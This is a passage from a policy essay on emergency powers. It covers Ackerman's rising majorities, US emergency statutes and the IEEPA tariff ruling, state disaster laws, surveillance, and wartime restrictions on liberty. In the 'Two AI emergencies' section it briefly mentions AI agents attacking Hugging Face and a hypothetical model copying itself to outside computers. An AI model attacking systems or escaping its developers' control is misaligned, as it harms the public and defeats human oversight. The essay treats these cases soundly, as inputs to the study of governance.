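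Their claim about information is weakest when a government is most likely to invoke it. Ackerman points out that security services that failed to foresee an attack know little just after it and want to hide their errors. In an AI emergency, the best information may belong to a company, so a court that deferred to the president could be deferring indirectly to whatever the company had told him. Public opinion is also a poor safeguard for a small group that bears most of the burden of emergency measures, because the majority may be content with them.

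In *The Constitution of Law*, David Dyzenhaus defends the courts but acknowledges their failures. He distinguishes rule by law, which requires only that some statute authorise what the government does, from the rule of law, which also requires the government to respect principles such as individual liberty. His main example comes from apartheid South Africa, where a statute let the police hold people for interrogation for up to ninety days. Two judges ruled that denying one detainee, Albie Sachs, reading matter would punish him, and that Parliament could hardly have intended to punish an unconvicted man. The country's highest court reversed them because the statute's purpose was to put psychological pressure on detainees. According to Dyzenhaus, the security forces took the decision as a sign that they could torture with impunity.

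Both courts interpreted the same statute, and one read it in favour of liberty. Dyzenhaus concludes that law contains the means to resist Schmitt's view, provided that judges use them and the legislature and executive do their part. He thinks that recent American theorists who try to answer Schmitt end up supporting him. The South African case shows that judges had a choice, but most of them decided against liberty, which is a good reason not to make judges the main safeguard.

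### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman gives that role to the political opposition. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed letting the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every two months after that 80%.

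For the US Congress, with all seats filled and everyone voting, the numbers are as follows.

| Majority required | House: votes to continue | House: votes to end | Senate: votes to continue | Senate: votes to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 218 | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| 60% | 261 | 175 | 60 | 41 |
| 70% | 305 | 131 | 70 | 31 |
| 80% | 348 | 88 | 80 | 21 |

The first Senate row leaves out the vice president's casting vote. The 80% rule would apply after a little over six months on the shorter timetable and seven and a half on the longer. If both chambers must agree, 21 senators could then end an emergency that every member of the House wanted to keep. On the shorter timetable, keeping an emergency going for two years would take twelve votes in each chamber, nine of which would need 80% support.

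A government could not avoid the rising majority requirement by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day, because the threshold for a new declaration would fall only gradually, on the same schedule by which it rose. Rising majorities also give the executive a stronger motive to hide embarrassing facts, since it must win over its opponents. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition most of the seats on the oversight committees and give those committees immediate access to all documents. The government would compensate detainees who turned out to be innocent.

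South Africa's post-apartheid constitution has a simpler version. Parliament can approve a state of emergency and extend it once by simple majority, for up to three months, but each later extension requires a 60% majority. Ackerman saw that one party could defeat the purpose of this rule, because the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency without any other party's votes.

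The government exposed another gap in 2020 when it responded to Covid-19 by declaring a state of disaster under an ordinary statute. The statute let a minister extend the declaration month by month, and the government kept it in force for two years. This gave the government less power than a full state of emergency would have, but enough to confine people to their homes. Requiring rising majorities therefore limits only the powers that a government cannot obtain another way.

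Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, attacked Ackerman's scheme. The scheme may defeat itself because Ackerman describes politicians who panic, or profit from panic, and then needs the same politicians to adopt and keep his limits. Ackerman concedes that a constitutional amendment is out of reach in the United States and proposes a statute instead, which a frightened Congress could repeal. His answer is that presidents want a clear legal power to detain suspects, and Congress could refuse to grant it without the limits. Repealing those limits later would at least require a public vote, whereas under the present American system an emergency can continue without one.

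### American emergency law in practice

Between the Depression and the Cold War, Congress passed at least 470 statutes that gave presidents extra powers during a declared emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the emergencies then in force and set rules for new ones. The president must publish the declaration, name the statutes he will use and report to Congress. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a notice. In November 2001 President Bush renewed an emergency over Iran that was already twenty-two years old. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. According to Ackerman, neither chamber had done so as of 2004.

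Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, and Congress replaced the provision with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

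This happened in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency would have ended at the first vote because its supporters lacked even a simple majority in either chamber. The main difference is that an American emergency continues when Congress does nothing or cannot agree, whereas Ackerman's would end.

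Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, more heavily than any other emergency statute. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then freeze foreign assets and regulate many international transactions, including imports.

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the Act to impose tariffs. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* lists duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and an effective rate of 145% on most Chinese ones. "Reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner followed that April, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

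In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Court reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president had based his claim on two words in the Act, sixteen words apart, which "cannot bear such weight", as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that relied on a broader doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly when it delegates powers of great economic importance. Justice Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates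 IEEPA Tariffs*.

The ruling supports Dyzenhaus, since a court read an emergency statute narrowly and ruled against a central policy of a sitting president. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that domestic law has to do more to limit emergency powers now that World Trade Organization rules have lost their force.

But the check was slow. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so importers kept paying until February 2026. The Supreme Court decided only what the Act permits a president to do in an emergency, not whether there was one. Trump responded with a surcharge under a 1974 trade law that allows one for 150 days unless Congress extends it. This suggests that a fixed time limit in a statute can restrain a president more predictably than a judge's reading of a vague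 word.

### Two AI emergencies

IEEPA would cover only some AI emergencies. A president could probably use it to block dealings with a foreign developer, but not to respond to an accident that an American company's model caused at home. It also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and a company that publishes its model's weights might claim it too. In a domestic emergency, a president would turn to other statutes, such as the Defense Production Act, and governors would turn to state disaster laws.

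Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute in October 2026, wants legislatures to revise those disaster laws before anyone uses them on AI. Many were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, yet they cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. Legislatures in several states limited such powers only after governors had used them against Covid-19, when the question had become partisan. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

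Under Frazier's proposed reforms, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

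Suppose AI agents disrupt a regional power grid. The blackout would be obvious, so a governor could immediately send generators to hospitals and open shelters without first establishing that AI caused it. The cause would matter only for measures aimed at AI itself, such as ordering a data centre to disconnect a system, and establishing it could take more than 14 days. After agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to conclude that the agents were probably its own, according to its incident report. METR published its independent investigation in late August, six weeks after the attack.

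A legislature applying Frazier's rules might therefore have to vote before an independent body had determined what happened. It could accept a provisional finding for the first two weeks and require a full one for any renewal. It would also have to authorise temporary disconnection explicitly, because a company could call that commandeering. With those additions, the reforms suit a blackout well. They would not help if the servers were in another state, where the governor has no authority.

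A developer's unverified warning is a much harder case. A company might tell a governor that one of its models can take hospitals offline and may have copied itself to outside computers, when nothing has failed yet and most of the evidence is inside the company. Frazier would not let a lab's internal warning justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny. That requirement protects the public from honest mistakes and from companies that exaggerate a danger to get the state to restrict their competitors, but it delays the response if the warning is true. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not publish most of their best evidence.

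The state may need less power in such an emergency than it seems. A company that fears its own model can switch it off without anyone's permission. The governor lacks information about the danger, so a legislature could let a warning trigger narrow powers for a few days: sending inspectors, ordering the company to preserve its records and alerting hospitals. Broader powers would wait until the inspectors confirmed the danger. The initial powers would not be enough if copies of the model were already spreading, but there would then be evidence for the inspectors to find.

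Ackerman's scheme fits this second case badly. He designed it to reassure the public after an attack that everyone had seen, and he argues that terrorism does not threaten the existence of Western democracies. He concedes that a blank cheque for the executive might be a plausible response to a threat that did. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone believe they face that kind of threat, so they could accept his reasoning and still reject his limits. The best reply is that a blank cheque is most dangerous while the threat remains unverified, because a president could gain unlimited power by claiming that the threat exists.

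### A danger with no end date

Even a verified danger may be permanent, though every rule discussed so far assumes that conditions will eventually return to normal. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy, and the knowledge of how to build such a model would remain even if someone could.

Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution, which allows a state of emergency for ninety days and one extension of sixty, because the emergency must then end even if the danger continues. He thinks this gap between law and reality encourages governments to break the law. His own rule could produce the same gap. If a constant danger persuades 75% of legislators, the emergency survives the 70% vote but ends at the next, which requires a larger majority, even though the danger is unchanged. He also admits that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became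 frequent enough. Frazier's demand for fresh evidence raises a similar problem, since the old evidence of a permanent danger may still be valid.

The alternative is to handle a lasting danger through ordinary legislation, as countries do when they license nuclear plants and inspect aircraft year after year. An emergency declaration would then cover only the months a legislature needs to pass a statute, and its expiry would put pressure on legislators to finish. Companies and citizens could challenge the statute in court under the usual rules.

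Gross's worry applies fully here, because exceptional powers can do the most lasting damage once they become ordinary law. The South African detention statute originally needed renewal every year, but later statutes allowed indefinite detention. An essay in New Humanist recommends that legislators debate such laws in public, limit their scope and make them reversible. It criticizes the EU's AI Act for having periodic reviews but no hard sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. However, a deadlocked legislature could let a useful safety rule expire under such a clause. It would therefore make sense to attach sunset clauses to powers over people, such as surveillance and detention, and to let technical duties on companies continue until the legislature repeals them.

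### Surveillance and the fear of catastrophe

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world in which survival might require permanent surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have come close if anyone could have made them from common materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present condition, in which states can do little to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has no effective government, and some people will do almost anything.

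Ordinary policing might fail to stop everyone who could destroy a city. As a hypothetical example, if one person in a hundred million were able and willing to do so, a world of eight billion would contain 80 such people, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss about one. Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He does not recommend building it, and he acknowledges that a despot could use it.

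That last admission is the most serious objection, because a system able to stop every lone attacker could also stop every opposition movement, and the mistake might be impossible to correct. The system would also make many errors. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten thousand, it would flag 800,000 people to find the 80. Watching individuals also would not restrain a state that was itself the danger, and Bostrom looks to stronger global governance for that. The case for universal surveillance is weaker still for frontier AI, at least for now, because few companies can train the most capable models and they need enormous data centres. Inspectors can monitor those data centres without watching everyone. That would become harder if dangerous models became cheap to train or if their weights leaked.

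The investor Peter Thiel fears the response to AI's dangers more than the dangers themselves. New Humanist describes him as an early critic of AI rules written out of fear, which he thought might do more damage than they prevented. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he went further and argued that a global tyranny could come to power through constant talk of existential risk and promises of safety. The New Humanist essay makes the related argument, without Thiel's theology, that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and often find later that the fear was exaggerated.

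Thiel has invested in OpenAI and in Palantir, whose software governments use to analyse data about people. These investments don't prove him wrong, though it is odd to warn of a surveillance state while profiting from tools that could serve one. A stronger objection is that the argument provides no evidence about whether the danger is real. The essay cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. A risk of that size would justify considerable precautions even if many people were exaggerating it.

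AI regulations also differ greatly in how much power they give a state. Requiring a handful of companies to admit inspectors gives it little power over anyone else, far less than putting a recording device on every citizen would. Emergency powers could still be used if AI were left unregulated. After a preventable disaster, a frightened public would probably accept far harsher measures than it would have before, and officials would be writing the limits on those measures during the panic.

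## Wartime restrictions and how far they were reversed

Officials who suspend a right in wartime usually call the suspension temporary. Historians can check how often it was, because most of these wars and emergencies ended long ago.

### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known grounds for doubt in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided the growth of government around a crisis into five stages: ordinary growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment and ordinary growth again. Government shrinks during the retrenchment but remains larger than it would have been if the old trend had continued, and this difference is the ratchet effect.

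Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 2% a year. After six years without a crisis, it would reach about 113. If there is a war and the government reaches 120 over the same six years, the ratchet is about 7. If it reaches only 110, it is larger than before the war, but there has been no ratchet. The theory is hard to test because Higgs was more interested in the government's authority over people than in its budget, and nobody has a good way to measure authority.

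In his explanation, a frightened public demands action, and officials respond with orders where they can, because orders hide costs that taxes would reveal. Conscripting soldiers, for example, looks cheaper than paying enough to attract volunteers. By the time the crisis ends, the new agencies have employees and clients who want to keep them, judges have approved the measures, and people are used to them. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, governments reversed much of their wartime growth, but the rest remained in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

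Governments can also revive a power after years without using it. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany. President Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country, more than fourteen years after the fighting stopped. In 1977 Congress restricted the Act to wartime and passed IEEPA, the statute Trump used for his tariffs, to cover other emergencies.

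As the F. A. Hayek Program points out, Higgs thought a crisis would enlarge the state only if ideology also favoured a larger state. The depression of the 1890s left the federal government much as it was, because President Grover Cleveland and many voters did not think relief was its job. The condition about ideology makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, since one can always blame ideology when the state does not grow after a crisis.

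The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib, thinks most of the growth in government would have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had only a mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914. In the United States, federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, according to the Independent Institute. The population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per person fell by about 30%, though state and local employment grew much faster than federal employment.

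These objections concern a theory about the size of government, but a state can grow by paying pensions without silencing anyone, and it can imprison its critics on a small budget. The relevant evidence for liberal institutions is which rights the government suspended, who decided, which checks kept working, what ended the restrictions, and what remained afterwards.

### American speech prosecutions in the First World War

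Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after declaring war on Germany. The Act covered spying, but it also set a penalty of up to twenty years in prison for attempts to cause disloyalty in the armed forces or obstruct recruitment. It also let the Postmaster General keep offending publications out of the mail. In May 1918 Congress added the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to use "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the government, the flag or the uniform.

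Prosecutors charged more than 2,000 people under these laws and convicted over 1,000, almost none of them for spying. Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a Socialist, received a ten-year prison sentence for a speech in Canton, Ohio.

Congress did refuse to give President Woodrow Wilson the power to censor the press, which the House struck from the Espionage bill by 184 votes to 144. Elections also went ahead in November 1918, and Wilson's party lost both chambers. The courts did little to limit the restrictions. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Socialist who had mailed leaflets against the draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of harms Congress had a right to prevent. A week later the Court upheld Debs's sentence. By November 1919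 Holmes had become more protective of speech, and he dissented in *Abrams v. United States*, but seven justices voted to uphold sentences of up to twenty years for throwing leaflets from a building in New York.

The repression continued after the armistice. Debs went to prison in April 1919, five months after the fighting stopped. The following winter, amid fear of a communist revolution, Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer ordered raids in which agents arrested thousands of immigrants. Louis Post, the acting head of the Labor Department, cancelled more than a thousand deportation warrants.

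Congress repealed the Sedition Act in the winter of 1920–21, less than three years after passing it. Debs won over 900,000 votes for president from his cell in 1920. Wilson had refused to release him, but Warren Harding, who won the election, released him at Christmas 1921. The last federal prisoners convicted under the wartime speech laws got out in December 1923, under President Calvin Coolidge.

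The Espionage Act is still in force, and prosecutors now use it mainly against people who leak secrets. But American protection for speech eventually became much stronger than it had been before the war, the opposite of a ratchet effect. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The ruling came half a century too late to help the people imprisoned under the wartime restrictions.

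### Britain during the Second World War

In August 1939 Parliament gave ministers broad power to make defence regulations. Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain people without charge or trial if he was "satisfied" that it was necessary. After Members of Parliament objected that October, the government rewrote the regulation to require "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had, for instance, hostile associations.

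He detained few people until the following May. That month, Parliament debated the failed campaign in Norway, and Neville Chamberlain's government won the vote by 281 to 200. Its majority of 81 was well below the usual figure of over 200, and Chamberlain resigned two days later. MPs had removed a prime minister during a war, though not to protect liberty, and Winston Churchill's new government soon extended 18B to members of organisations it considered sympathetic to the enemy. The government held about 1,400 people under the regulation in the late summer of 1940, many of them British fascists, and about 1,800 over the whole war.

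The government also used an older power to intern some 27,000 Germans, Austrians and Italians, including many Jewish refugees from the Nazis. MPs and newspapers criticised this within weeks, especially after a German submarine sank a ship carrying internees to Canada, drowning hundreds. The government released most internees within about a year, while Britain was still in great danger.

People detained under 18B could put their case to an advisory committee, which often recommended release, though the Home Secretary could refuse. The courts gave them almost no help. Robert Liversidge, a businessman, sued over his detention and demanded to know the grounds for it. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him by four to one. The majority held that if the Home Secretary honestly thought he had reasonable cause, judges could not ask whether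 he actually had it. Lord Atkin dissented, accusing his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". The ruling removed most of the effect of the "reasonable cause" wording that MPs had won two years earlier.

Because Parliament repeatedly extended its own term, nearly ten years passed between general elections. Voters still filled vacant seats in by-elections, and the main parties governed in coalition, so no single party gained much from the delay.

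The government revoked 18B on 9 May 1945, the day after victory in Europe and five years and eight months after introducing it. By then very few people were still detained under it. Other controls lasted longer. Food rationing continued until 1954, and identity cards remained compulsory after the war. In 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show a policeman his card. The judges who heard his appeal in 1951 upheld his conviction but criticised the use of a wartime law in peacetime, and a new government abolished the cards in February 1952. Senior judges also began to reject *Liversidge* in the 1960s.

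### The internment of Japanese Americans

Ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed an executive order that let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. General John DeWitt applied it to everyone of Japanese descent on the West Coast. The government moved about 120,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, to inland camps without charge.

Congress made it a crime to disobey the military commanders' orders, with almost no debate. Elections, newspapers and courts continued, but for nearly three years none of them stopped the mass detention of people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The military case for it was weak even then. Hawaii was closer to Japan than the West Coast was, and people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of its population, but the authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of them.

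On 18 December 1944, in *Korematsu v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld by six votes to three the conviction of a citizen for staying in his home area. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claimed an urgent need. The same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the Court unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty the government did not dispute. It ruled that the president's order did not authorize her detention, and it did not decide the constitutional question.

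The War Department announced the end of the mass exclusion one day before the Supreme Court decided *Endo*, probably because officials knew how the Court would rule. The case therefore helps explain the timing. But Roosevelt's advisers had told him by the spring of 1944 that the exclusion no longer had a military justification, and he waited until after the November election to end it. The last camp closed in March 1946, seven months after Japan surrendered.

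Many families had lost their homes, farms and businesses, and a 1948 law compensated them for a small part of what they lost. In 1971 Congress barred the government from imprisoning citizens without statutory authority. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence contradicting the army's claims. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 provided an apology and $20,000 for each surviving internee, and the government paid about 82,000 people. Chief Justice Roberts repudiated *Korematsu* in 2018, in an opinion that upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

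### Germany's Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures when public order was seriously disturbed. These measures could include suspending seven basic rights, among them personal liberty, free expression and the privacy of the post. The Reichstag could revoke the measures, but the president could then dissolve it, as Hindenburg did in 1930.

Germany recovered from emergency rule once, in the 1920s. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the emergency powers in Article 48 of the Weimar constitution 136 times before he died in 1925, in response to attempted coups, regional uprisings and the economic collapse of 1923. In November 1923, as Hitler attempted a coup in Munich, Ebert gave executive power over the country to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Seeckt gave it back early in 1924. The parties supporting the republic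 could still assemble a majority, and governments rarely needed Article 48 for the rest of the decade.

The same article produced a different result after March 1930, when the governing coalition broke up during the Depression. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning governed by presidential decree. The number of laws passed by the Reichstag fell from 98 in 1930 to 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then to more than 60. The election of July 1932 was still competitive, but its result made parliamentary government impossible. The Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats, which was enough to block any government but not to form one.

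Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 in July 1932 to depose the elected government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. The constitutional court ruled in October that the Prussian ministers kept some formal rights, but it left Papen's government in control of the Prussian administration and police.

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 suspending all seven rights until further notice. By the end of April the Prussian police had taken about 25,000 people into what they called protective custody. In March the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws by itself. Nazi stormtroopers lined the hall during the vote, and the Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding.

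The decree of February 1933 remained in force for twelve years, until the Allies defeated Germany. West Germany's constitution of 1949 gave the president no comparable power. It also barred parliament from dismissing a chancellor without electing a successor, so parties united only by opposition to a government could no longer bring it down.

### American surveillance after September 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Before then, investigators seeking foreign intelligence could obtain records from only four kinds of business, such as storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and needed specific facts linking a person to a foreign power (Liu 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Section 215 of the Act extended their reach to "any tangible thing", and at first they only had to specify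 that the records were for an authorised investigation.

The largest programme began on the president's authority rather than under that law. Soon after the attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) started collecting records in bulk of whom Americans telephoned, when and for how long. The government brought the programme under section 215 only in 2006, with orders from a court that meets in secret. A single order to a telephone company could cover more than 100 million people, according to POGO's *the history and future of mass metadata surveillance*.

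Congress had given section 215 and a related wiretap power a sunset clause, and in 2004 it attached one to a third power, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. Liu notes that the Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used this third power. Congress postponed the expiry of the powers eight times, each time by public vote, but most legislators and nearly all voters did not know about the bulk collection until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013.

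After that the checks began to work. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The three powers lapsed for a day in early June before Congress renewed them in the USA FREEDOM Act. The act ended bulk collection and required the government to name a specific person, account or device. The NSA could still obtain the records of a suspect's contacts and of their contacts, and in the last seven months of 2018 it collected data on 19 million telephone numbers. This smaller programme cost over $100 million in three years and repeatedly gathered data it should not have, according to PCLOB, the federal privacy board. By 2020 the NSA had stopped using it.

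All three powers expired in March 2020 because the two chambers could not agree on a renewal. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the Senate passed a 77-day extension without reforms and the House left town without voting on it. The affected parts of the statute returned to their wording of 25 October 2001, except for investigations already under way and offences that had already occurred. This nearly complete legal reversal came more than eighteen years after the emergency began, and largely by default.

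Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, has been much harder to end. It lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, after tighter approval rules that Congress wrote into law in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026) cites a court order showing that FBI officials broke their own rules in searches about racial justice protests and the attack on the Capitol.

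In April 2026 about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block longer renewals of section 702, and Congress passed a ten-day extension. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that a second extension, of 45 days, followed. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that a third attempt failed on 11 June. Section 702 expired the next day.

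Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the statute expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the expiry stay valid until they run out, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved a full year of surveillance in March. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, notes that companies must still hand over the data. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. In June, two Senate committee chairmen had also asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill any gap. If a president can do that, surveillance may continue even after a sunset clause ends the statute that authorized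 it.

In November some leading Democrats wanted to renew the power before their party took control of Congress in January, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress not to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, arguing that AI now makes it much cheaper to analyse data about Americans. The renewal was still undecided on 18 November. A court may force a change before Congress does. In February 2025 a federal judge became the first to require a warrant for some searches of the data, but whether the government must comply depends on an appeal, described in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

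### What best explains recovery

| Case | People affected | Duration | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US speech prosecutions | More than 2,000 charged | Sedition Act under 3 years; last prisoners freed in 1923 | Repeal and presidential clemency | The Espionage Act |
| British detention under 18B | About 1,800 | 5 years 8 months | The government, at the end of the war in Europe | *Liversidge*, until later judges rejected it |
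| Japanese American internment | About 120,000 | Exclusion nearly 3 years; last camp closed after 4 | The War Department, a day before *Endo* | Lost property; *Korematsu*, repudiated in 2018 |
| German decree of February 1933 | About 25,000 held in Prussia by the end of April | 12 years | Military defeat | A new constitution without Article 48 |
| US bulk telephone records | Over 100 million | About 14 years | A leak, a court ruling and a new statute | A smaller programme, since abandoned; section 702 is separate |

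The end of a war only partly explains when restrictions were lifted. Peace makes a restriction harder to defend, but someone still has to remove it. The British government revoked Regulation 18B within a day of victory, but American prosecutors and police kept pursuing radicals after the armistice of 1918. Other restrictions were lifted while the conflict continued. Britain released most of its foreign internees during the worst part of the war, and the exclusion of Japanese Americans ended eight months before Japan surrendered. The bulk telephone programme ended although nobody had declared the fight against terrorism over.

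Competitive elections have a mixed record too. After Harding won the presidency, he freed Debs, whom Wilson would have kept in prison. Britain, by contrast, revoked Regulation 18B two months before voters chose a new government. Roosevelt kept innocent people in camps for months because an election was coming. The bulk collection of telephone records continued through the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, partly because it was secret. The German elections of 1932 are the strongest evidence against relying on voters, because so many of them chose parties that wanted to end the republic.

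Court rulings mostly came too late to help the people affected. *Brandenburg* came fifty years after *Schenck*, and the Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* after seventy-four. *Endo* and the 2015 ruling on telephone records are the best evidence that courts can undo restrictions, but both depended on how the judges read an order or a statute rather than on a constitutional right, and both came after the sense of danger had faded. Later rulings may deter similar measures, but they cannot explain why the original ones ended.

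A working legislature fits the pattern best. The other four restrictions ended in countries whose legislatures could still refuse money, question ministers or repeal laws. The Reichstag had lost those powers, and the German decree lasted until military defeat. The contrast within Germany is especially useful because the constitution was the same in 1924 and 1933, but by 1933 the Reichstag was less able to form a majority and the president was less loyal to the republic. The Depression had also made the second crisis much deeper, so the two cases are not fully comparable.

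Two American cases count against this explanation. Congress was working normally when it passed the Sedition Act and when it backed the removal of Japanese Americans. A legislature that can end an emergency measure may not want to if the measure is popular and the people it harms have few votes. Japanese immigrants could not become citizens until 1952. The same reluctance may also explain why British MPs acted sooner for the refugees, whose hatred of the Nazis was obvious, than for the fascists.

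Five famous cases, three of them American, cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that Higgs's ratchet applies more strongly to laws and precedents than to the number of people detained, which fell to almost nothing in Britain and the United States. An AI race most resembles the surveillance case, because neither has an armistice and much of the activity in both is secret. Congress could have stopped the bulk collection of telephone records at any time, and the sunset clause made it vote repeatedly, but it did not act until a contractor illegally told the public what those votes had been about.

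## Statistical studies of emergencies and democratic decline

Political scientists and economists have compared hundreds of emergencies, far more than historians can examine individually, but their data are cruder. The data usually record that a government declared an emergency and how experts later rated the country, but not whom the emergency hurt or what ended it.

### Do democracies decline more often in emergencies?

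Lührmann and Rooney (2019) describe *When Democracy has a Fever* as the first statistical test of whether democracies are more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They compared records of declared emergencies in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to judge how democratic countries are. A democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they raised the figure to 75%. Both papers covered the same number of countries and the same period, so the estimate is sensitive to how the researchers define their terms or build their model.

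*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) reports that V-Dem's experts identified 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Its model adjusts for other influences such as economic development and inequality. If all 54 cases fell within the sample, the risk was about 2% a year. A 75% increase would raise that to 3.5%, so most democracies would still get through a year of emergency without serious decline.

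The article also reports that democracy collapsed in 86% of cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency. But this figure covers only countries already in serious decline, and the article gives no matching figure for declines without an emergency.

Some of the association may come from the ratings themselves. An emergency usually suspends rights and moves power to the executive, and V-Dem's experts take both into account. A harsh emergency could therefore lower a country's score even if the government later reversed these changes.

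### The selection problem

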